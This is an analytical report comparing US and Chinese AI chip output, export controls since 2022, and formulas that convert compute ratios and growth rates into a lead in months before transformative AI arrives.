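# US and Chinese AI chip output: growth rates and the lead they imply before transformative AI

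## What is being compared, and in what units

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips. The companies that build the most capable models are in the United States and China, but American companies design the best chips and hold far more of them. China is building its own chip industry from a low base and under export controls, which are limits that the US and its allies place on selling it advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines. How long the American lead lasts depends on how much compute each country has today and how fast that amount grows.

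Suppose China's compute grows fivefold each year and America's 3.4-fold, but America starts with about nine times as much. How many months separate the two when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI able to change the economy and the balance of power on the scale of an industrial revolution? America's lead shrinks every year at these rates, so the answer depends on the date of arrival. It also depends on what is growing. Both rates come from a comment under the forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*. The commenter compared Chinese chip production rising fivefold a year with an American rate of 1.5-fold every four months, or about 3.4-fold a year, and called the assumption flawed. The American rate comes from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, and describes the compute of one company. The question in this form therefore compares a country's yearly output with a single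 firm's holdings.

### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ so much in computing power that a simple count of them is not very informative. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, sets one H100e at a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. TPP, which US export rules also use, is a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 989 times 16 is about 15,800. Dean counts only chips that are at least roughly a quarter as efficient as an H100.

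Converting chip counts to H100e makes Nvidia's lead over Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, much larger. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips and Huawei 1.5 million of its Ascend chips, a ratio of about four to one. In H100e, the estimates are 23 million and 880,000, or 26 to one, because the average Nvidia chip is equivalent to nearly four H100s and the average Ascend to about 0.6.

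A chip's usefulness depends on its memory bandwidth as well as its rated speed. Bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a chip's memory and its processors, often matters more when a trained model is generating an answer, because the chip has to reread the model's weights repeatedly. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but comparable bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that, at an assumed price of $20,000, it may match Nvidia's B300 in bandwidth per dollar, though the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Counting chips in H100e therefore understates Huawei's strength in that kind of work.

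Software has the opposite effect. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, is twelve years older than Huawei's CANN, which developers often describe as unstable and poorly documented. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 76% of the H100's speed on paper, but it reached only about 60% in tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Many Chinese teams therefore reserve their Nvidia chips for training and run finished models on Huawei's.

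The unit also leaves out the links between chips, which matter because a large training run uses tens of thousands of chips. Huawei's links are slower, though it partly compensates by joining 384 chips in one system, where Nvidia joins 72. Energy efficiency is left out too. Nvidia's B200 does about twice as many operations per joule as the 910C, but this is a smaller handicap in China than it would be elsewhere because energy there is cheap and abundant, according to *2028* (2026), by the American AI developer Anthropic. Epoch AI judges overall that Huawei's chips probably deliver less in practice than their H100e figure implies, mostly because of the software.

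### Production, stock and who can use it

Compute production is the compute in the AI chips made in a year. Compute stock is the compute in all the AI chips a country or company holds at one time. When production is growing quickly, one year's production is a large share of the stock. Dean projected that the world would produce 25 million H100e in 2026 and have a stock of 40 million at the end of that year, so well over half of the world's AI compute would be less than a year old.

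The growth factors of production and stock (the number by which each multiplies in a year) can still differ widely. Suppose a country holds one million H100e, mostly imported, and its own factories made 100,000 last year. If they make 500,000 this year, production grows fivefold and the stock grows by half. China has been in something like this position. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips entered China legally. Chinese production could therefore rise fivefold while Chinese compute grows much more slowly, at least until domestic chips make up most of the stock.

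The project share is the part of a country's compute that its leading AI developer can use. This includes chips the developer rents, as OpenAI does from companies such as Microsoft. Much of a country's compute goes to work unrelated to building frontier models. Dean's 3.4-fold rate depends heavily on growth in a similar share. He projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it 1.5-fold, which together give 3.4-fold growth. The share cannot keep rising that fast, because Dean put it at 15–20% for the end of 2027, and another four or five years at that rate would give one company all the AI compute in the world.

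For China, Dean estimated that companies there used about 14% of the world's AI compute in late 2024 and that all of them together put only a fifth of that into developing general-purpose AI. If the government merged their efforts, as happens in *AI 2027*, the Chinese project's share would jump without any new chips. Dean also credited China with about half of the compute outside the US and China's largest technology companies, because so much of it was in Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese firms probably rented it or smuggled it into China. Compute located in China, compute that Chinese firms own and compute that they can use are therefore different totals, and the last is the one that matters for a race between models.

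### How an AI chip comes together

Nvidia designs chips, and other companies manufacture them. A foundry makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, by lithography, which uses light to project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A foundry without EUV machines can partly compensate by exposing the same layer several times with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) equipment, but this slows production and raises costs and error rates.

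Memory makers stack memory dies to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the packaging step, the logic dies and HBM go side by side on an interposer, a base layer whose thousands of tiny wires carry data between them. A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers now put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chips combine two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

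| Step | American side | China |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Huawei |
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | None of its own likely until after 2030 |
| Logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Huawei's domestic partners |

Without EUV machines, SMIC makes less dense chips than TSMC, and a smaller share of them work. TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 113 million for SMIC's best process in mass production, according to Epoch AI. Blablová and Rahman put the share of working chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre lines below 50% in mid-2025, when TSMC's was 90%. For now, though, the supply of HBM limits Huawei's output more than the supply of logic dies does.

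Nvidia chips made in Taiwan count as American because the US government has a large say in where they go. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that TSMC depends on equipment from the US and its allies, and that since 2022 the US has barred it from selling advanced chips to China. This convention is based on who controls the chips, so it would no longer hold if China seized Taiwan. Some of the output counted as Chinese has also been assembled from foreign parts. TSMC made an estimated two million or more Ascend logic dies for Huawei's shell companies after the controls began, and a teardown of Huawei's 910C found TSMC dies alongside South Korean memory.

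### Export controls since 2022

The US Commerce Department announced the first broad export controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) followed a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia sold China the H800 and the H20, weaker chips that fell under the thresholds. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and on more chipmaking equipment.

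In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. The government halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 by requiring a licence, and in July Nvidia announced that licences would be granted. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to consider exports to China of a stronger chip, the H200, case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. The chips must be below 21,000 TPP, or about 1.3 H100e, and a product's shipments to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American users.

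Few of these chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Nvidia said on 17 November 2026 that it had stopped shipping, after selling China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the previous quarter, and some 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so approving these imports would add about two-thirds as much computing power to China's stock as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

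Chinese companies can also rent chips they are not allowed to buy, and the latest rules restrict this. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) describe BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirming that exports to a company headquartered in China need a licence even if the branch receiving the chips is elsewhere. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP, which is only about 760 H100e. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now face licence requirements of their own, and that BIS has formally withdrawn most of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to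 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments. If the rule works, the amount of compute Chinese firms can use will move closer to the amount located in China.

Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that three export-control bills would join the annual defence bill. One of them would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips, a generation beyond the H200, to China for at least 18 months. On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included three chip measures. The measures were not yet law, but the House could vote within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill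 with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

### Transformative AI and a lead in months

There is no agreed test for transformative AI. Anthropic associates it with a "country of geniuses in a data center" and expects it by 2028. Dean's forecast is more extreme, with a leading company running about a million copies of a superintelligent system at fifty times the speed of human thought by the end of 2027. If Chinese compute is growing faster than American compute, choosing an easier milestone implies both an earlier date and a larger American lead at that date.

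People want that lead expressed in months because a leader can use the time to test a system before release, or to use the system before a rival has one. A government cannot work out from a ratio of nine to one how long it can wait. Anthropic argues that tighter policy could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, though it competes with the Chinese developers and so has an interest in the policy.

"Lead" can refer to several quantities. The compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the follower's at the same date. The compute lag is how long ago the leader had the compute that the follower has now, and the arrival gap is the time between the leader and the follower reaching the same level of compute or capability. The lag and the gap differ when growth rates differ, because the lag depends on how fast the leader has been growing and the gap depends on how fast the follower will grow. The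 capability lag is how long after the best American model a Chinese model of equal measured ability appears, so measuring it doesn't require counting chips. It can be much shorter than the compute lag if Chinese developers use their chips better, or if they train on the outputs of American models, as Anthropic accuses them of doing.

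## How two growth rates become a gap in months

To convert a compute ratio into months, we calculate how long compute takes to grow by that factor. If the leader has eight times as much compute as the follower, and the follower's compute doubles every six months, the follower needs three doublings, or 18 months, to reach the leader's present level. Few ratios are a whole number of doublings, so the general formulas use the natural logarithm (ln), which turns repeated multiplication into addition.

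### The three formulas

Let R be the compute ratio, gL the leader's yearly growth factor and gF the follower's. The leader's compute t years ago was its present compute divided by gL^t. The follower's compute today is the leader's present compute divided by R. The two amounts match when gL^t = R. Taking logarithms of both sides gives t × ln gL = ln R, and therefore:

**compute lag = ln R / ln gL**

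For the arrival gap, the clock starts when the leader reaches a given level. The follower then has to multiply its own compute by R, and it does so at its own rate:

**arrival gap = ln R / ln gF**, with R taken on the date when the leader arrives

R changes from year to year unless the growth factors are equal. If it starts at R0, then after T years it is R0 × (gL/gF)^T. Parity is the date when this equals one:

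**years to parity = ln R0 / ln(gF/gL)**

The follower catches up only if it grows faster than the leader. If it grows more slowly, the lag and the gap both increase every year.

Sicherl (1987) derived these formulas in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, originally to compare wages between men and women and living standards between regions. Sicherl called the lag an "ex-post" time distance, which can be measured from good records, and the gap an "ex-ante" time distance, which policy can still change.

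### A worked example

The scenario *AI 2027* describes a race between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. StanislavKrym, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, used its figures in a 2025 post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* The post mostly simulates an invasion, but it begins with a case in which nothing interrupts either country's growth. In May 2025 OpenBrain's chips perform 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations a month and DeepCent's 7.2 × 10²⁵, a ratio of 8.9. OpenBrain's compute then grows 3.4-fold a year and DeepCent's fivefold, and according to the post, DeepCent catches up in January 2031.

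The natural logarithms of 8.9, 3.4 and 5 are about 2.185, 1.224 and 1.609. The compute lag in May 2025 is therefore 2.185 / 1.224, or 1.79 years, a little over 21 months. Parity comes after 2.185 / (1.609 − 1.224), or about 5.7 years, which agrees with the post's date. The post's code uses 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375 for OpenBrain's growth instead of 3.4, and this small difference brings parity forward by more than a month, to December 2030.

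| Date | Compute ratio | Compute lag (months) | Arrival gap if the leader arrives then (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 8.9 | 21.4 | 16.3 |
| May 2026 | 6.0 | 17.6 | 13.4 |
| November 2027 | 3.4 | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| May 2030 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| January 2031 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The lag shrinks by nearly four months a year and the arrival gap by nearly three. The arrival gap is shorter than the lag because DeepCent covers the remaining distance at its own, faster growth rate. If OpenBrain reaches the critical level in November 2027, DeepCent reaches it about nine months later, in August 2028. The compute lag measured in August 2028 would also be nine months. The arrival gap therefore equals the lag on the day the follower arrives, and a lag measured today overstates it whenever the follower is growing faster.

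DeepCent's arrival date does not depend on OpenBrain's growth, so if transformative AI needs a fixed amount of compute, each month of delay for OpenBrain shortens its lead by a month. If OpenBrain's compute grew threefold a year instead of 3.4-fold, it would reach its November 2027 level about three and a half months later, and the gap would shrink from nine months to under six.

### The absolute gap can widen while the ratio shrinks

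The ratio of OpenBrain's compute to DeepCent's falls from the first day, but the difference between them grows for almost five years. In the first year OpenBrain adds about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations a month and DeepCent 2.9 × 10²⁶, less than a fifth as much, because fivefold growth from a small base adds less compute than 3.4-fold growth from a base nine times as large. The difference more than triples in that year. It peaks in April 2030 at about 116 times its starting size, then falls to zero over the next eight and a half months.

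Two analysts could therefore look at the same data in 2028 and disagree about who is gaining if one measures the gap in chips and the other measures it in months. The gap in chips affects what each side can do on a given day, such as how many more copies of a model the leader can run. It is a poor guide to timing because it is still close to its maximum less than a year before parity.

### The same ratio is a longer lead when growth is slow

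In the example, the compute ratio reaches five in autumn 2026. A fivefold ratio is a compute lag of 16 months if the leader's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, 24 months if it grows 2.25-fold (Dean's projection for the world's stock of AI compute), and more than seven years if it grows 1.25-fold.

The figure of 1.25 also comes from Dean, who expects growth in the number of chips to slow from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold after 2027, when AI chips will have taken up much of the capacity of TSMC's most advanced production lines. But he also expects each chip to improve about 1.35-fold a year, so compute would grow 1.69-fold a year. At that rate, a fivefold ratio would be a lag of about 37 months, compared with seven years if chips stopped improving.

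How much time a given percentage lead represents depends on the growth rate. In one of Sicherl's examples, men's average wage in 1976 was 37% higher than women's, and men had reached the women's 1976 level in 1969, so the 37% lead amounted to seven years. If compute grows 3.4-fold a year, a 37% lead in compute amounts to about three months.

The same ratio can therefore imply different leads in different periods. If American growth slowed from 3.4-fold to 1.69-fold a year, China's lag would eventually more than double even if the ratio stayed at five.

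### From production to stock

To turn a forecast of production into one of stock, suppose that a country's rate of production is now p and has long been growing by a factor of g a year. Its rate t years ago was p / g^t. Adding up all past production gives a stock of p / ln g. A country whose production grows fivefold a year therefore holds only about 0.6 years' worth of its current rate of production, and one growing 3.4-fold holds about 0.8 years' worth. Dividing the leader's stock by the follower's gives:

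**stock ratio = production ratio × (ln gF / ln gL)**

If the follower's production grows 5-fold a year and the leader's grows 3.4-fold, the correction is 1.32, so a leader currently making ten times as much compute as the follower holds about 13 times as much. If the leader's production grows only 2.25-fold a year, the correction is 1.98 and the leader holds about 20 times as much. The slower grower has more past production relative to its current output, so comparing current output makes a fast-growing follower look closer than it is.

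Published figures usually cover a whole year's production, not the rate on the last day of the year. The stock is then the year's production multiplied by g / (g − 1), and the correction for 5-fold against 3.4-fold annual growth falls to 1.13. Dean's projections fit this formula well. He projects that world production will rise 2.4-fold in 2027, from 25 million H100e to 60 million. The formula gives a stock of 103 million, compared with his own figure of 100 million.

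Chips also wear out or become obsolete, and Dean assumes they remain usable for about four years. This hardly matters when production grows 3.4-fold a year, because chips older than four years would make up less than 1% of all chips produced to date. At 1.25-fold growth they would make up about 41%, so the simple formula would badly overstate the stock.

Imported chips are a larger problem for the formula. The country in the earlier example has one million H100e, mostly imported, and its factories made 100,000 last year. If production keeps growing fivefold a year and imports stop, its stock grows 1.5-fold in the first year, 2.7-fold in the second, 4.1-fold in the third and 4.8-fold in the fourth, reaching 79 million H100e. Applying the fivefold rate to the original stock would give 625 million.

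The follower also catches up in production before it catches up in stock. The leader's advantage in stock keeps growing as long as it produces more than the follower, so the advantage is largest when their production is equal. In the example, DeepCent starts adding compute as fast as OpenBrain in April 2030 but doesn't have as much in total until January 2031.

The same arithmetic applies if the milestone is a total amount of computing work, as for a training run, rather than a level of compute. At these growth rates, the gap is then two months longer because the leader has been doing large-scale work for longer. StanislavKrym also tried a version in which progress depends on the square root of compute, so quadrupling a company's chips only doubles its rate of progress. If both companies had long been growing at these rates, that would add about four months, making the gap for November 2027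 about 13 months instead of nine.

### From compute to capability

The compute needed for a given ability falls over time. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the performance for a tenth of the price, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The paper describes two effects of greater efficiency. Smaller investors can now afford an ability that only the largest could afford before (the access effect), and the largest investors can do more with the same money, so they keep reaching new abilities first (the performance effect).

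Their model starts from money, which buys compute at a price that falls as hardware improves. Counting in H100e already takes account of better hardware, so only the algorithms have to be added. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed ability by a factor of a each year, and both sides have them, the follower closes in on the leader's earlier achievement at a rate of gF × a:

**arrival gap = ln R / ln(gF × a)**

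Pilz and colleagues cite research on image classifiers in which the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months, which makes *a* about 2.5. This rate may not apply to frontier language models. If it did, the example's gap for November 2027 would fall from nine months to six, but the date of parity in compute would not change. If OpenBrain kept all these improvements secret and DeepCent found none of its own, OpenBrain's effective compute would grow about 8.6-fold a year and DeepCent would never catch up.

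Copying mainly helps the follower. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference by inventing their own methods, imitating published ones, or training on the outputs of stronger models (loosely called distillation). It finds distillation the most promising. Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

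A threefold saving for the follower alone would divide R by three. At fivefold growth, this would shorten the arrival gap by eight months at any date, leaving less than one month in the example for November 2027. But this overstates the follower's gain, because the follower cannot train on a model's outputs before it has access to that model, and the leader may not release its strongest systems. Epoch AI also points out that frontier companies can run more of the best models to speed up their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

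### How much the inputs matter

With the same starting ratio of 8.9, other growth factors give the following gaps in months. A negative number means the Chinese company arrives first.

| American growth | Chinese growth | Arrival after 1 year | After 2.5 years | After 5 years | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4x | 5x | 13 | 9 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3x | 5x | 12 | 7 | −3 | 4.3 |
| 3.4x | 4x | 18 | 15 | 12 | 13.4 |
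| 3.4x | 3.4x | 21 | 21 | 21 | Never |
| 2.25x | 2.25x | 32 | 32 | 32 | Never |
| 3.4x | 2.25x | 38 | 48 | 63 | Never |

Parity dates are far more sensitive to errors in the inputs than arrival gaps are. If Chinese growth is fourfold instead of fivefold, the gap after two and a half years rises from nine months to 15, but parity moves from 5.7 years away to 13.4. This is because the parity formula divides by the difference between the logarithms of the two growth factors, which are so similar that a small error in either factor changes the result a lot. Errors in the starting ratio matter less. At fivefold growth, doubling the ratio would lengthen the arrival gap by about five months at every date and delay parity by 1.8 years.

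The length of the lead depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives if the two countries' growth factors are far apart, but not at all if they are equal. So people who disagree about whether America has a long lead may agree about chip output and disagree about when transformative AI will arrive.

Epoch AI did this kind of conversion for real language models, using data up to January 2025. It looked at models that were among the ten largest by training compute when released, in China and elsewhere. Since late 2021, training compute had grown 2.9-fold a year in China, while the trend elsewhere was 4.8-fold a year. At its own growth rate, China would have needed about two years to match the level already reached elsewhere. A different fit to the same data gave 3.5-fold annual growth for China and a catch-up time of a year and a half.

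Growing 2.9-fold a year for two years produces a ratio of about 8.4, close to the 8.9 in StanislavKrym's example. But DeepCent, growing fivefold a year, would need only 16 months to close the gap as it stood in May 2025. The Chinese developers in Epoch AI's data were also growing more slowly than their rivals, so at those rates they would not reach parity.

### When growth is not constant

The results so far all assume that growth factors stay the same for years, an assumption StanislavKrym called "flawed" in the comment on Huawei's CloudMatrix. That comment used the fivefold rate for the growth of China's compute production, but the earlier post used it for the growth of one fictional company's compute.

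Part of DeepCent's growth comes from gathering chips already in China. Dean projects that China's share of the world's AI compute will stay at about 13%, so Chinese compute grows about 2.25-fold a year, like the world's. For one Chinese project to grow fivefold a year, its share of the country's compute must rise 2.2-fold each year. In *AI 2027* the project already has almost half of China's compute by mid-2026. At that pace it would have every AI chip in the country by about May 2027, and after that it could grow only as fast as the national stock.

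If OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute kept growing 1.5-fold a year after 2027, it would reach 51–68% by January 2031. DeepCent would need an equal share to catch up, and the two shares would add up to more than 100%. Parity in January 2031 is therefore impossible unless the world's stock of AI compute grows faster than Dean projects.

World growth has also varied. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Leading developers are still expanding faster than the total. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the world's compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

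The formulas also work when growth rates change, if one adds up the logarithms period by period. The arrival gap is then the time the follower takes, from the day the leader arrives, to multiply its compute by R. Suppose that the rates of 3.4 and 5 hold until May 2027 and that both companies then grow 2.25-fold a year. The ratio stays at 4.1 from then on, so the gap for any later arrival is ln 4.1 / ln 2.25 years, or 21 months. If both then grew only 1.69-fold a year, the gap would be 32 months. Under constant growth, it was nine months for an arrival in November 2027 and two months for one in May 2030.

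Chinese chip production could reverse this. Once a single project has all of China's chips, it can grow only by adding new ones, so fast-growing domestic production would eventually make its total stock grow faster. Suppose that after May 2027 the Chinese project's compute grows fourfold a year while OpenBrain's growth slows to 2.25-fold. If OpenBrain reaches transformative AI in November 2027, the Chinese project is then ten months behind. The two projects have equal compute in autumn 2029, more than a year earlier than in the original example. If transformative AI needs the compute that OpenBrain will have in May 2030, the Chinese project reaches it almost three months before OpenBrain.

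## Forecasts of chip output on the American side

The 3.4-fold growth rate in the worked example comes from Dean's forecast of April 2025. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all rely on the same few manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea, so Dean estimated how many AI chips those manufacturers could make, and then how much of the world's compute the leading company would use. He did not forecast American output separately.

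### Building a forecast from parts

Dean splits the growth of compute into two factors. The computing power of a given area of silicon grows 1.35-fold a year, and the amount of silicon the industry turns into AI chips grows 1.65-fold. Their product is about 2.2, which Dean rounds to 2.25.

The efficiency figure comes from comparing two Nvidia chips. Dean expected the Rubin chip to perform six times as many operations a second as the H100, the standard chip three years earlier. But Rubin would contain about 2.4 times as much silicon, so performance per unit of silicon would rise 2.5-fold over three years, or 1.35-fold a year, which matches the historical trend.

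To forecast production, Dean looked at packaging, HBM and wafers. TSMC's advanced packaging capacity grew 2.5-fold in 2024, and the company planned to expand it 1.6-fold a year through 2026. Dean assumed that TSMC would beat this plan and double capacity every year, then divided by 1.2 because newer packages are harder to make, which gave about 1.65. He reasoned almost identically about HBM. Output had also grown 2.5-fold in 2024, SK Hynix projected 1.6-fold growth in demand, and Dean expected taller memory stacks to reduce a doubling to 1.65. His figure is therefore a judgement that falls between the suppliers' projections and their growth in 2024.

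AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023, so wafers did not limit output at first. Dean projected that the silicon area needed for AI chips would grow about eightfold by 2027, which would still be only a quarter of the 2023 capacity. He expected wafers to become scarce after that.

The leading company's rate of 3.4 also depends on its rising share of the world's compute. Dean assumed this company was OpenAI and expected its share to grow from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. About a third of its growth, measured in logarithms, comes from the rising share and needs no extra chips.

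### The forecast's record

Chip sales have grown faster than Dean projected. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier.

| | Dean's forecast | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| World production, 2025 | 11 million H100e | About 13 million |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
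| Growth of world stock, 2025 | 2.1x | About 3x |
| World production, 2026 | 25 million H100e | 23 million from Nvidia alone |
| Growth of leading company's compute, 2025 | 3.4x a year | About 4.5x (OpenAI) |

Dean's forecast of the 2025 chip stock was close partly because two errors offset each other. He started from 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, whereas Epoch AI's figures imply fewer than seven million, and he then forecast growth that was too slow. The number of chips sold differs from the number running because chips take time to install, which Epoch AI assumes is one or two quarters.

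Dean's forecast for 2026 looks clearly too low. Nvidia supplied 65.5% of the compute that the main chip sellers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. If its share has stayed the same, Epoch AI's estimate of 23 million H100e from Nvidia implies about 35 million worldwide, 40% more than Dean projected. The cumulative total sold would then grow 2.7-fold, to about 55 million, by the end of the year. This fits the 2.6-fold growth in capacity that Epoch AI reported in November.

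Nvidia's accounts are consistent with this. Its quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion, double the figure a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Epoch AI finds that a dollar has historically bought about 30% more AI compute each year, so a doubling of revenue implies about 2.6 times as much compute. However, Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales from the company's revenue, its comments on earnings and estimated prices, so this is not an independent check. If those prices are wrong, both calculations are wrong.

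The leading company also grew faster than expected. OpenAI's compute rose from 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). This estimate is firmer than those for its rivals because OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres. Google DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI, since the estimate for it ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100e.

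### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Dean used Nvidia as a guide to the whole market. This worked while other suppliers grew at a similar pace, but Google is now growing faster. Google designs its tensor processing units (TPUs) with the American chip company Broadcom. According to Voronoi, Google's chips supplied 976,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025, and Amazon's supplied 221,000. Broadcom's TPU shipments alone reached two million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a more powerful model.

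Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reported that Broadcom's AI chip revenue more than tripled in a year to $16.7 billion, and that its chief executive said the AI business might double in 2027. Amazon's chips matter most to Anthropic, which had the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s in Amazon chips at a single site in Indiana at the end of 2025. Nvidia's sales therefore understate the growth in American chip output. But Google's TPUs also need advanced silicon, packaging and HBM, so some of their growth uses supplies that Nvidia could have had.

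Announced deals cover far more chips than are running. Broadcom has arranged financing for more than 20 gigawatts of data centres for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. That is about six times the capacity the two companies had at the end of 2025. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracked two million Nvidia Grace-Blackwell chips that were running, being installed or announced, and found that only 5% were running in July.

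### Why growth is likely to slow

World compute grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so the latest figure of 2.6-fold is already a slowdown. Epoch AI sees hints of further slowing in quarterly sales, but they are not statistically significant. Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin chips by July 2026, so any further slowing could be a lull between chip generations.

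The leading companies also cannot keep increasing their share of the world's compute indefinitely. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five best-supplied American developers add up to 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or about 38% of the compute then running if chips take three months to install. If the compute of all five grew fourfold a year while the world total grew 2.6-fold, they would have all of it by spring 2028. With threefold growth in the world total, they would reach that point about a year later. One company could keep gaining share for longer, but only by taking it from the other four.

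After that, a developer could grow fourfold a year only if the whole industry did. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, close to 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would require this spending to more than double every year, even with cheaper compute, and considers that feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that longer construction times also slow expansion, because investors prefer to build in stages and see the returns on each one.

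The research company SemiAnalysis cut its forecast for AI chip spending in 2030 to $923 billion, citing slower revenue growth at AI developers, tighter financing and delays to 5.8 GW of American data centres, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). 456X Semi-AI (2026), in *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*, adds that the forecast for 2027 is now $627 billion and that falling prices explain most of the cuts. On these forecasts, spending would grow only about 14% a year between 2027 and 2030. If each dollar bought 30% more compute each year, production would grow about 1.5-fold a year. Growth in the stock of chips would slow more gradually. If the stock grew 2.5-fold in 2027, it would still grow 1.9-fold in 2028 and 1.6-fold in 2030, ignoring chips that wear out.

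### Lithography machines and silicon

The margin of unused wafer capacity that Dean describes is shrinking. *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Morgan, 2026) reports that AI chips brought in about a third of TSMC's revenue by mid-2026. Their share of wafers may differ. Once AI chips use a large part of the existing production lines, further growth depends on new lines, which need EUV machines from ASML.

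Supplying the chips for a gigawatt of data centres takes about 3.5 of ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, according to the investment platform Longport. It puts ASML's output at about 70 of these machines a year, rising to 80 the next year and barely 100 by 2030. The 3.5 machines cost about $1.2 billion in total, compared with $50 billion for the data centres, so AI companies can easily afford them. Output is limited because ASML's suppliers of lenses and light sources cannot expand quickly.

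Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, assumes that chipmakers will have about 700 EUV machines by 2031. If chipmakers used all their EUV capacity for AI chips from 2026 onwards, they could supply 780–870 GW, and if they used half, they could supply 390–430 GW. The paper forecasts that world AI capacity will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031, which would require a little over 40% of all EUV capacity over the period.

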